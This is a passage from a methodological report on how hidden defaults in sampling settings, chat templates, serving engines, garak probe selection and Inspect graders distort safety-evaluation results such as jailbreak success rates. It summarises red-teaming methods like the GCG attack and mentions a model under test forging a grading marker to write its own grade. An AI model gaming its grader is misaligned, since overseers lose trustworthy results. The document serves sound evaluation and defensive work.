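Developers who publish a model's weights often include a generation_config.json file with recommended sampling settings. If a request leaves a setting out, the engine may take it from this file. According to its documentation, Modular's engine uses the user's value if there is one, otherwise the value in the model's file, and otherwise its own default. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* refers users to this file, which for Llama 3.3 70B sets a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9.

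vLLM's server loads the file by default, according to its current documentation, but an operator can restore vLLM's own defaults with the option "--generation-config vllm". Earlier versions loaded the file only if the user asked for it, according to the sample code in vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling*. Two teams could therefore serve the same weights with the same command and get different sampling settings because they installed vLLM at different times.

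Inherited values can cancel a setting that evaluators send. In March 2025, a vLLM user found that raising the temperature of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, had no visible effect on the server. ywang96 (2025), a member of the vLLM project, traced this to the model's settings file, which sets top-p to 0.001 and top-k to 1. The server applied the user's temperature, but top-k then discarded every token except the most likely one. At that time, vLLM read the file only when it ran as a server, so the same model responded to temperature when a program called vLLM directly. Evaluators can avoid this problem by setting top-p and top-k explicitly whenever they set a temperature.

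The file can also shorten answers. If it sets max_new_tokens, vLLM limits the output of every request on the server to that number of tokens.

### Output limits

On most services, a reasoning model's reasoning and its answer share one output limit, so the model can reach the limit before it starts answering. In *Reasoning_effort”: “none" is not being respected (gpt 5.1)*, a user of OpenAI's API describes asking GPT-5.1 for eight answers of up to 100 tokens each, with reasoning off. All eight came back empty, and the bill showed 800 reasoning tokens, because the model had reasoned anyway and used the whole limit each time.

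If a share *c* of answers reach the limit before they are complete, then

accuracy = (1 − *c*) × accuracy of complete answers + *c* × accuracy of incomplete answers

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 512 tokens, complete answers on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, were right 99.0% of the time and incomplete ones 31.8%. If 30% of the answers were incomplete, the score would be about 79%, and the score alone would not show that the model had reached the token limit.

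The most direct evidence comes from Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*. They gave four models three sets of mathematics and science questions at temperature 0 and varied only the output limit, in seven steps from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 56,476 answers. An answer that reached the limit before giving a result counted as wrong. The best model changed with the limit:

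| Test | Limit | Best model | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% | gpt-oss-20b, 48.6% |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 94.9% | Qwen3 32B, 91.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 512 | Llama 3 8B, 21.2% | Llama 3.3 70B, 13.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9% | gpt-oss-20b, 27.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 51.0% | Llama 3.3 70B, 50.0% |

All of these leads except the last are statistically significant. At 512 tokens, the smallest model scored highest on graduate-level science, presumably because it reached its answers in fewer tokens. Even at 4,096 tokens, Qwen3 32B hit the limit on 59.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B.

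The study's second finding is harder to accept as stated. Models answered some questions correctly under a low limit but incorrectly under a higher one, which the researchers call overthinking. This remained true of up to 19.1% of questions after they excluded incomplete answers. But an output limit only cuts off the text, and it isn't normally part of the model's input. At temperature 0, an answer that fits within 1,024 tokens should be identical with a limit of 4,096. Small differences between runs on the host's hardware are a more likely explanation. If so, the finding shows how much answers can vary between runs even at temperature 0.

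Other studies agree about the main effect:

- In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a limit of about 2,000 tokens instead of 8,000 cut a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.94%, and 93.3% of its answers hit the limit.
- Phi-4-reasoning fell from 72.23% to 53.48% with a limit of 1,024 tokens in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), while models that don't reason first stayed fairly stable.
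- Unfinished reasoning can be worse than none. At half the full token budget, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with reasoning and 53% without it in *Broken Chains* (2026).

Raising the output limit stops helping above a certain point, which depends on the test. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising it from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none, but in a separate comparison on 1,319 questions, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved none and harmed one. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), reasoning models with a limit of 32,768 tokens ran out on fewer than 1% of the questions in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but on 6.8% to 11.4% of the harder AIME questions. A limit chosen for an easy test may therefore be too low for a hard one, and the hardest tests are usually those for dangerous capabilities.

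These are all mathematics and science tests. In a test of refusals, a low limit probably matters less when the model refuses, because refusals come early. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". But when the model gives a long harmful answer, the limit may cut off the part that would have counted as a failure. Both kinds of error make a model look safer or less capable. They are easy to find because most services report why each answer stopped, and "length" means that the model reached the limit.

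A server may also drop the end of an overlong prompt without warning, so the model never sees the question, as El Filali and Bedar describe. In a safety test, this could remove the harmful request and leave only harmless background, which the model would answer without any failure. Some engines can instead cut the beginning of the prompt, which could remove the system message containing the safety rules. For example, *Sampling Parameters*, a documentation page for the vLLM variant nm-vllm, lists an option that keeps only the last *k* tokens, though it is off by default. The context length can also depend on the hardware, because vLLM has an automatic setting that picks the longest context that fits in GPU memory.

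### How many answers per prompt

As with garak's FAIL verdict, more answers give a model more chances to fail. If it fails on a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance of at least one failure in *k* independent answers to one prompt is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *p* = 0.02:

| Answers per prompt | Chance of at least one failure | Expected share of answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
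| 5 | 9.6% | 2% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 2% |

Papers use "attack success rate" for both columns. The share of failing answers estimates how often an ordinary user would get a harmful reply. The chance of at least one failure is more relevant to somebody willing to ask ten times. A wrong setting can change which of these is measured without changing the label. If evaluators request ten answers per prompt but the harness collects only one, and the report gives the share of prompts with at least one failure in ten, the model will look nine times as safe as it is. The inherited top-k of 1 in Qwen2.5-VL would have nearly the same effect even if the harness collected all ten answers, because greedy answers to the same prompt are nearly identical.

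The formula also assumes that every prompt has the same failure rate. If 2 prompts in 100 always produce a failure and the other 98 never do, the average failure rate is still 2%, but the share of prompts with at least one failure also stays at 2%, however many answers the evaluators collect. Real test sets fall somewhere in between, so evaluators can't convert a failure rate for one answer into a rate for ten without the answers to each prompt.

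*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how far the two measures can differ. Unchanged harmful requests seldom succeeded when the researchers took one answer to each. When they took 100 answers to each of 50 requests, every request had at least one answer without a refusal phrase, so a grader that looks for such phrases gave a success rate of 100%. Many of those answers were incoherent, and human readers found a real success for about 42% of the requests. If all the requests were equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 0.54% per answer would be enough to produce that 42%.

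### Refusals at different temperatures and seeds

The largest recent experiment on this question is in *The Instability of Safety*, which the discussion of default temperatures mentioned for its grader. It put 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds, and a grader sorted the 70,080 answers into refusals, partial answers and compliance. The table shows the share of requests for which the five seeds did not all get the same label:

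| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Higher temperatures made the verdicts less consistent, but they didn't make the models more compliant on average. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because more answers were incoherent. An unintended temperature might therefore leave the overall refusal rate almost unchanged while changing which requests the models comply with.

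Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. Llama gave identical text for all five seeds on 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 on 17.6%. The text probably varied because of rounding differences on the graphics processors. The grader also caused some of the variation, giving different labels to identical answers in at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 inconsistent cases at temperature 0.

The variation was concentrated in a minority of requests. Judging by the study's breakdowns, about 6% of all answers complied. If every request had been equally likely to get a compliant answer, about 70% would have got at least one in 20 attempts. Only 13% did (454 of 3,504 combinations of request and model), and the median number of attempts needed for those was two. In the detailed analysis of Llama, 89.3% of the 112 requests for copyrighted text got unstable verdicts, compared with none of the 15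 about self-harm. Results from a set with many copyright requests would therefore overstate how erratic a model is about weapons or malware.

The study recommends at least three answers per request, because with Llama the majority verdict from three matched the majority from all 20 about 95% of the time. This is reasonable advice for estimating typical behaviour but not for finding rare failures, since a request that drew a compliant answer 8 times in 20 could still count as a refusal.

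*SafeStart* (2026) reran seven unchanged models on 472 harmful requests, changing only the order of the prompts, and the attack success rate moved by up to 2.75 percentage points. A two-point difference between two single runs therefore isn't enough to show that a setting had an effect. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* tested a temperature of 2, far above normal use, on requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding. Within four tokens, 43% of the new answers departed from the usual opening, but about half of those were still refusals, worded differently.

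Larger models may behave differently, and some reject temperature settings. For those models, evaluators can only repeat each prompt under the provider's settings. They often repeat it only a few times. *RefusalBench* (2026), which measures refusals of biology research prompts, used one temperature, 0.7, and five answers per prompt, and acknowledges that five are too few to describe rare behaviour. If a model does something in 2% of its answers to a prompt, five answers will miss it about nine times out of ten. Evaluators would need 149 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

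## The serving software and the text it adds to prompts

A harness usually sends a model a list of messages labelled "system" and "user". A model's weights can't read such a list. They take in one sequence of tokens. Serving software, on the evaluators' own machine or at a host, connects the two:

1. It may add text of its own, such as a default system message or today's date.
2. A chat template joins the messages into one string, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends.
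3. A tokenizer splits the string into tokens and may put a special beginning-of-sequence token in front.
4. The inference engine computes the probabilities, adjusts them according to the sampling settings and draws tokens until the answer ends.

Each step has defaults that a printout of the harness's settings normally doesn't show. Azure lost the reasoning-effort setting in the first step. The request format can also change scores. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own request format and OpenAI's widely copied one.

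### Chat templates

Developers train a chat model on conversations in one format, and the template has to reproduce that format. Several versions of a template may be in use. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, measured how the choice of version affects a safety result for Llama 3.1 8B. They used GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps changing the string until the model is likely to begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here". They ran 250 steps on each of 100 requests and counted an attack as successful if any step produced a harmful answer.

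| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Default template from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models | 85% |
| Template recommended by Meta, the model's developer | 77% |
| Meta's template, weights quantized to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

With only 100 requests, the eight-point gap between the two templates could be chance, but the drop to 47% is far too large to be explained that way. An evaluator who forgot the system message would have reported a much safer model, even though a careful researcher might try any of the four setups.

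A single invisible token can have a similar effect. Llama 2 begins every answer with a whitespace token, which the tokenizer doesn't add automatically. When Beyer and colleagues left it out of GCG's target phrase, the attack succeeded on 63% of requests instead of 91%. Software usually removes such tokens when it converts an answer back into text, so nobody would find the mistake by reading the answers.

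Leaving out the whole template does much more damage. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ASCII Attack*, sent 640 prompts to Gemma 4 31B with its template and again without it. Half the prompts used a jailbreak and half asked about the same topics directly. With the template, one answer in 640 was degenerate, meaning empty, very short or stuck in a loop. Without it, 487 were. Three graders then disagreed about whether the model had become more dangerous:

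| Grader | Jailbreak success with template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.6% | 19.7% |
| WildGuard | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| JailbreakBench's grader | 25.6% | 13.4% |

Across both kinds of prompt, Llama Guard 3 marked 115 answers generated without the template as unsafe, but 94 of them were gibberish. A simpler rule that searches for refusal phrases would have shown an effect of 52.5 points, because it would not have counted a loop of repeated words as a refusal.

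Anyone who read a few of these transcripts would notice the problem, but a small change to a template is harder to spot and can arrive with a software update. Most models have their template in the model file, but Gemma 4 31B uses one built into Ollama, a program for running models locally. A new version of Ollama could change the text the model receives even if the model file stays the same. Gu and colleagues suspected this when their two rounds of tests gave different results for Gemma. They compared the two versions of Ollama they had used and found identical templates, so something else must have caused the difference. Their main database recorded the Ollama version for only 23.25% of its rows, so nobody could make this check for most of the results.

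### Requests with tools

The template also affects whether an agent can act. In an agent test, the harness sends a list of tools that the model may call. The serving software writes this list into the prompt, then converts the model's text back into a structured call. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same kind of request to four serving programs:

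| Program | What it does by default |
|---|---|
| Ollama | rejects the request for Phi-3 and Gemma 3, accepts it for Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.2 |
| llama.cpp | accepts it for all of these, including the weights Ollama rejected |
| vLLM | rejects it until the operator turns on two options |
| SGLang | accepts it, but returns the call as plain text unless the operator chooses a parser |

Ollama reported an error, but the harness retried, gave up and saved the sentence "Failed to get response after multiple retries" as if the model had written it. Counting tool calls in the saved transcripts would have given zero for Phi-3 and Gemma 3, although neither model had received the prompt. In a test of dangerous agent abilities, a count of zero would look like evidence of safety.

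For models that Ollama accepted, extra text in the prompt greatly changed the share of valid tool calls. When Tang and Zheng added a written list of the tools and the required format, the average share for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B rose from 23% to 82%. But relying on written instructions alone lowered the share for Llama 3.2 from 60% to 44%, because Llama already had its own format for tool calls. These percentages are rough, since each model ran only eight episodes, and the researchers don't use them to rank the models. The rejections happened every time, so they don't depend on sample size.

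### Default system prompts and today's date

Harnesses also add text. According to NVIDIA's documentation, garak's core file contains the system prompt "You are an AI model and this is a system prompt", which probes send to chat models wherever possible unless they have their own. A default garak scan therefore doesn't test the model with an empty system message, or with the one its users will get. Epoch AI compared four implementations of GPQA Diamond. Two send no system message, one always sends "You are a helpful assistant", and in OpenAI's simple-evals the message depends on the model.

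Those messages stay the same from day to day, but the default templates of Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss add the current date above whatever system message the evaluators write. Qwen3's template doesn't add the date, but the model still gave the correct one when researchers called it through OpenRouter with an empty system message and no internet access. A service between the researchers and the model must have inserted it.

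In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested whether the date in a system message affects test results. They ran the same tests on nine open models for every date in 2024, changing only the date in the system message. They also confirmed that repeated runs with the same date gave identical answers.

| Test | Average gap between best and worst date | Largest gap for any model |
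|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (three sets) | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

Translation scores also moved, by up to 2.84 BLEU points. No date was good or bad in general. When two models were tested on the same questions, a given date moved both scores in the same direction 51% of the time, which is close to chance. The date acts like random noise that stays fixed for a day, so repeating a test ten times in one afternoon won't average it out.

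The gaps in the table overstate the usual effect because they compare the best and worst scores from a whole year. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the gap is 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across dates is only about 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, two dates picked at random would typically differ by about 0.6 points. The tests may also have been smaller than they appear. The paper lists 14,042 questions for MMLU and 1,319 for GSM8K, but most of the gaps it reports are whole multiples of 1/285 for MMLU and 1/132 for GSM8K. If the runs used subsets of 285 and 132 questions, the largest gap, 14.4 points on GSM8K, is a difference of about 19 questions.

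Even so, changing the date affects scores at least as much as several factors that researchers already worry about. For the same model and test, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of the average score, the same as across six wordings of the system message. It was 0.61% across batch sizes (how many prompts the engine processes together) and 0.52% across number formats.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 over one week in December 2025, and its score on GPQA Diamond varied by up to four points. Two runs on the same day always gave the same score, which is consistent with the date causing the variation, though OpenAI could have changed something else on its servers between days.

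None of these were safety tests. Answers changed mostly on questions where the models had low confidence. Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 42% on those questions, compared with 84% on questions where its answer stayed the same. If refusals follow the same pattern, the date would mainly affect borderline requests. Evaluators can avoid the problem by removing the date from the template or using the same date in every run.

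### One model on six engines

Each engine has its own defaults, and there are many engines. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 products that can run a language model: 121 that users install themselves, 51 hosting platforms and 28 routers. They then used a language model to search more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and found 9,018 that had run models with downloadable weights. About 43% of these papers linked to code with a list of the software it needs. Among the 2,717 papers without usable code, 37% named the engine in the text. The researchers conclude that papers rarely report the engine, but this is somewhat stronger than their figures support, because they don't give the equivalent percentage for papers with code.

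Pape and colleagues tested whether the engine matters by running five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library, as the reference. They used the same type of graphics processor, a temperature of 0, the same 16-bit precision and one prompt at a time. They applied each model's chat template themselves so that every engine would receive the same text. They ran each model on four tests with twelve seeds.

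| Model and test | Reference | Lowest | Highest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 78.5% | 61.9% (Ollama) | 78.5% (reference) | 16.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 84.2% | 74.3% (Ollama) | 84.5% (LMDeploy) | 10.2 points |
| Qwen3 30B, GPQA Diamond | 45.5% | 40.2% (vLLM) | 45.5% (Ollama and reference) | 5.3 points |
| Qwen3 30B, GSM8K | 91.7% | 91.7% (vLLM) | 91.8% (Ollama) | 0.1 points |

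Across all 20 combinations of model and test, the median spread was about 3.3 points. On the mathematics, science and programming tests, most engines gave the same score with every seed, so a team that used only one engine could have repeated its test many times without noticing a problem.

The researchers also ran two of the models on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks on every engine. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the attack success rate varied by 8.9 points across engines and was 51.8% on vLLM.

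### Engine defaults

Two defaults explain most of the largest gaps. One adds a hidden beginning-of-sequence token to the start of the prompt. Ollama did this even in raw mode, which is supposed to leave the prompt unchanged. The templates for Llama and DeepSeek already supply this token, so the models presumably received it twice. Removing the extra one raised Llama's GSM8K score on Ollama by 8.3 points and DeepSeek's by 7.4. LMDeploy also added the token to DeepSeek's prompts, which lowered the model's score by 4.7 points. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template doesn't use the token.

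The other default is a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse recent tokens. Engines commonly apply it by dividing a recent token's raw score by the penalty if the score is positive. Ollama's default was 1.1. If the best next token has a raw score of 11 and has just appeared, the penalty reduces its score to 10, which puts it below a different token with a score of 10.5. The penalty can change the output even at temperature 0, because the engine applies it before picking a token. Turning it off raised DeepSeek's score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K by 11.7 points and Llama's by 1.7. Solutions to mathematics problems have to repeat the same numbers and symbols, which may be why the penalty did so much harm on this benchmark.

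For Llama, the two corrections add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly Ollama's 9.9-point shortfall from the reference. For DeepSeek, they add up to 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point shortfall, so the two effects must overlap. The record spread in this study therefore came mostly from ordinary silent configuration errors, which anyone who knows about them can correct. Pape and colleagues didn't repeat this analysis for JailbreakBench, so it isn't clear how much of the 8.9 points has the same cause.

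### Numerical drift

Engines also produce different results when their settings match, because computers round numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic, numbers just above 2,048 come in steps of 2. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048, and adding another 1 gives the same result. But if the processor adds the two 1s first, the total is 2,050. Engines gain speed partly by rearranging such sums. For example, prefix caching stores the calculations for text that several prompts share, so the engine processes a prompt in pieces and may add numbers in a different order. llama.cpp and Ollama also keep some intermediate results in 32 bits, which changes the rounding.

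These differences are tiny at first and build up from layer to layer of the model. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In the earlier example of a model choosing between "Sorry" and "Sure", rounding can't close the gap between raw scores of 3 and 1, but it can close the gap between 3.001 and 3.000. LMDeploy could differ from the reference even when two scores were exactly equal, because it took whichever token a parallel calculation happened to pick, whereas the reference always takes the token with the lower number in the vocabulary.

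A changed token affects everything after it, because the model reads its own answer so far before choosing each new token. If the first sentence of a solution sets up an equation instead of trying a few values, the model continues with that method and may make a mistake that it would otherwise have avoided. Long answers give this more chances to happen. If two engines choose different tokens with probability *q* at each step, the chance that their answers still match after *n* tokens is

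(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *q* at one in 1,000, about 82% of 200-token answers would match in full, but fewer than 1% of 5,000-token answers would. This helps explain why the reasoning models in the study were so sensitive. Models that don't reason first can also be affected by an early split. On GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama departed from the reference as early as the 12th token.

Many of these changes cancel out in the average. DeepSeek's final answers on Ollama differed from the reference on 27% of the GSM8K questions, although the scores were only 16.6 points apart. Drift also affected scores less than the defaults did, and in no consistent direction. On GPQA Diamond, turning off prefix caching raised DeepSeek's score by 3.5 points (seven questions) on Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points (one question) on llama.cpp. Evaluators can correct a hidden token, but they can't remove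 drift completely without giving up the optimisations that make engines fast.

### Whether the engine changes the conclusion

The engine often doesn't affect how models rank against each other. In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test, the five models finished in the same order as on the reference. The exception was GPQA Diamond on LMDeploy, where DeepSeek beat Qwen3 4B by one question after trailing it by five on the reference. This is good evidence that a different engine won't make a weak model score like a strong one. It is weaker evidence about closely matched models, because most of these models were far apart, with reference scores on GPQA Diamond ranging from 25% to 72%. Stable rankings also don't help when evaluators compare one model with a fixed safety threshold, because a shift of a few points can change the verdict.

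*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, August 2026) is a smaller study that separates the effect of the serving software from that of sampling settings. The researchers ran three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters through five software setups on six tests. The variance between setups was 0.00074 with greedy decoding and identical settings, 0.00112 when they allowed random sampling, and 0.00190 when they left every setting at its default. The first figure is about 39% of the last, so they attribute that share of the variation under default settings to the serving software itself.

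That share is specific to this experiment. The defaults included output limits of 16 tokens in vLLM and 20 in Hugging Face's library, while Ollama had no limit. With less extreme defaults, the software's share would have been larger. Ollama also used a converted copy of the weights, which may account for some of its differences.

Both studies found that Ollama's results differed most from the reference on average, and that the size of the difference varied greatly between models. Under greedy decoding, Gemma 3 1B's average difference from the reference was at most one point in every setup, while Llama 3.2 1B's was 5.5 points on Ollama. Llama also differed by 4.9 points when the researchers ran it through LangChain. That setup used the same engine and weights as the reference, so Masoudian and colleagues attribute the difference to how LangChain handles the prompt.

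Two of the six tests measured social bias, which is closer to safety than mathematics is. With greedy decoding, Llama's scores changed by an average of 3.7 points on the bias tests and 1.2 on the factual ones, while Qwen2.5's changed by 0.7 on the bias tests and 1.7 on the factual ones. Evaluators therefore can't measure an engine's effect on one model or one kind of test and subtract it from the results of another.

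## Which tests run and which model grades them

A harness with the right model, engine and sampling settings can still produce a wrong attack success rate if it runs fewer tests than the report implies or uses a grader that nobody chose.

### What "all" selects in garak

In garak, the default selection of probes is "all". The scanner turns that word into prompts in five steps:

1. It reads the selection. If the evaluators haven't made one, it starts with every module of probes.
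2. It looks these up in the installed version and keeps the probes that the code marks as active.
3. If the evaluators gave a tag, such as "owasp:llm06" (a category from a well-known list of security risks), it drops every probe without that tag.
4. Each remaining probe prepares its prompts. Probes that can adjust their number of prompts aim for at most 256.
5. garak sends each prompt as many times as the "generations" option requires.

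Because of the second step, "all" doesn't mean every probe, and the documentation is inconsistent about this. garak's introduction on Python's package index correctly refers to "all active probes". But garak's *Getting Started* says a default scan runs "all the probes", and NVIDIA's *Selecting Probes*, a guide to a product that runs garak, defines "all" as every probe in the library. NVIDIA's *probe reference* lists several probes that are off by default. One tries to override the system prompt with an audio file, and two others, EICAR and GTUBE, try to get the model to output the standard test strings for virus scanners and spam filters.

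EICAR and GTUBE are inactive probes in the av_spam_scanning module. Selecting the module by name runs only its active probes, so an evaluator who wants to run these two has to name each one.

By default, garak rejects misspelled or otherwise unrecognized probe names, but the option --skip_unknown makes it drop them and continue. This is risky with old scripts because names can change between versions. According to the release notes for version 0.10.0, garak's developers renamed the "replay" plugins to "divergence". A script that still listed "replay" and used --skip_unknown would skip those probes, run the rest and finish normally.

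NVIDIA has deprecated garak's separate options for probes and tags in favour of a single option, `--spec`, which can also select probes by tier, garak's ranking of their importance. Some newer probes work from a list of harmful intents. If the evaluators name no intents, garak again fills in a default, the safety branch of its list, according to its *run.spec selection grammar*.

Someone could describe any of these runs as a garak scan of the model:

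| How the run starts | What it contains |
|---|---|
| No selection | every active probe in the installed version |
| "all" plus the tag owasp:llm06 | only the active probes with that tag |
| The selection "tier:1" | only the probes ranked most important |
| The bundled "fast" file | a selection of light probes, with fewer detectors |
| The demo in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* | two probes |

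The second run is the easiest to mistake for a full scan. If somebody left the tag in a site file, the evaluators' own run file would contain "all", and they would report "all" too.

Two teams can also run garak the same way, without selecting probes, and get different tests if one uses version 0.9.0.16 and the other uses 0.10.0. The newer version turns on a jailbreak probe that had been off by default and adds one that hides instructions in a domain name's registration record. It also changes the list of phrases that one detector treats as refusals, so the same answer could get a different verdict. *Garak Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, reports that garak's maintainers warn that probes get harder over time and that nobody should rely on pass rates more than six months old.

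The "lite" option in garak, which is on by default, may not affect how thorough a scan is. NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema* describes it as restricting a run to fast versions of the probes. In garak's own guide, however, NVIDIA writes that the option only controls whether garak displays a caution that the run may not be very thorough. If the guide is right, someone who turns "lite" off to get a full scan gets the same tests without the warning.

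Leaving out one probe can greatly change a garak score, because the HTML report groups related probes and, by default, gives each group the score of its worst member. Suppose a model passes 99%, 98%, 97% and 96% of the attempts in four probes and 60% in a fifth. The group scores 60%, or 96% if the fifth probe is inactive or lacks the right tag. Averaging would give 90% with the fifth probe and 97.5% without it. NVIDIA advises against averages because they hide weak spots. That is sensible for a security scan, but it makes the headline score depend heavily on which probes ran.

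Skipping a test can also be legitimate. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, which covers a garak-based service, shows users how to leave out an attack strategy that needs translation models and run the rest. This becomes a silent configuration error only if someone who later reads the results or reuses the settings assumes that the test included translation attacks.

### Answers that never arrive

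Even when the right prompts go out, some answers may not come back. Suppose evaluators send 1,000 attack prompts to a model that gives harmful help 12% of the time. A complete run would contain 120 successful attacks. But the service drops 200 calls at random, the harness saves them as empty answers, and the grader marks every empty answer as harmless. The 800 real answers contain 96 successes, so the report shows

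96 / 1,000 = 9.6%

If the harness had excluded the missing answers, the result would have been 96 / 800, or 12%. More generally, if a share *m* of the answers goes missing at random and the harness counts them as harmless, the measured rate is (1 − *m*) times the true rate. Nothing in the report would look wrong, because the evaluators did send 1,000 prompts.

Inspect's model graders must end their reply with a line such as "GRADE: C". If Inspect can't find a grade, it records the answer as unscored and excludes it from the metrics, according to UK AISI's *Model Grading*. It doesn't ask the grader again. An empty answer from the target model can still count toward the metrics, because the grader may well return a readable grade for it.

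Leaving results out gives the right rate only if they are a random sample. In this table, the true attack success rate is 12% in every row, and 200 of 1,000 answers are missing for different reasons:

| Why the answers are missing | Successes among them | Counted as harmless | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network failures | 24 | 9.6% | 12% |
| Long, detailed answers time out, and many of these are harmful | 72 | 4.8% | 6% |
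| The provider's filter blocks them, so no harmful text reaches the user | 0 | 12% | 15% |

In the second row, both methods make the model look much safer than it is. In the third, counting the missing answers as harmless is correct, at least for evaluators who want to know what the public can get from the service. This resembles the choice of whether to score refusals as zero. Evaluators who don't know why answers are missing can only give a range. If they recorded 96 successes and 200 answers are missing, the true rate is between 9.6% and 29.6%.

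The grader can produce the same bias. Suppose the grader receives all 1,000 answers, but its own safety training makes it refuse to judge 60 of the 120 harmful ones. Inspect finds no grade in those 60 refusals and excludes the answers. The reported rate is then 60 / 940, or 6.4%, instead of 12%, and the excluded answers probably include the most harmful ones.

Inspect can also use a panel of graders, and it accepts a grade only if more than half of them return it. With three graders, an answer goes unscored if one reply is unreadable and the other two disagree, so the unscored answers tend to be the contested ones. Earlier versions used the most common grade instead, so upgrading Inspect can change how many answers count even if the panel stays the same.

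### How Inspect chooses a grader

Inspect's ready-made graders look for a model in three places, in this order:

1. the model named in the grader's own code
2. the model assigned to the "grader" role, for example with the command-line option --model-role
3. the model being evaluated

A grader named in a test's code overrides one that an evaluator specifies on the command line with "--model-role grader=". Usually, command-line settings take precedence over all others in Inspect.

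The third is more dangerous in a comparison between models. If nobody assigns a grader, models A and B each grade themselves, and readers can't tell from the scores alone how much of a difference comes from the models and how much from the graders. Test authors can make Inspect stop with an error when nobody has assigned a grader.

A grader can also receive less information than its designers intended. Inspect's standard prompt gives the grader a criterion for each question, taken from a field in the dataset. If that field is empty, the grader receives a blank criterion and may still return a grade. By default, it receives only the original question and the final answer from the conversation. In a multi-turn attack, it would therefore miss harmful text in earlier turns unless the evaluators turn on an option that includes the whole conversation.

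The grader has its own sampling settings. Unless evaluators configure them, it runs with the provider's defaults, often a temperature of 1.0 and no seed. Setting the test's temperature to 0 in the task doesn't fix this, because the grader is called separately. UK AISI recommends a temperature of 0 for the grader where the model accepts it, but for its example grader, GPT-6 Luna, evaluators have to turn reasoning off first.

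Regrading the same answers may not reproduce the same grades. Inspect now adds a random code to the markers around each part of the grading prompt, so that a model under test can't forge a marker and write its own grade. The code changes with every request, so the grader never receives exactly the same prompt twice. This makes grading somewhat less repeatable, but the protection against cheating is probably worth it in a safety test.

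In garak, each probe recommends detectors, and by default garak uses only the main one. For a probe that asks the model for a Windows 10 product key, the main detector looks for text in the format of a key, and an additional detector looks for signs that the model declined. A model that goes along with the request but never produces a key would pass the main detector but could fail the additional one. The version 0.12.0 notes on a mirror of garak's releases list a fix to enable these extended detectors by default, but the core file in NVIDIA's current guide has them turned off. Two teams using different versions could therefore apply different standards to the same answers.

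### What a changed grader does to the rate

Graders make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that a grader correctly marks as harmful. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly marks as harmless. If a fraction *p* of a model's answers are harmful,

measured rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the harmful answers the grader catches, and the second counts its false alarms. For a model with *p* = 0.20:

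| Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful answers caught | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 18% | 4% | 22% |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 10% | 1.6% | 11.6% |

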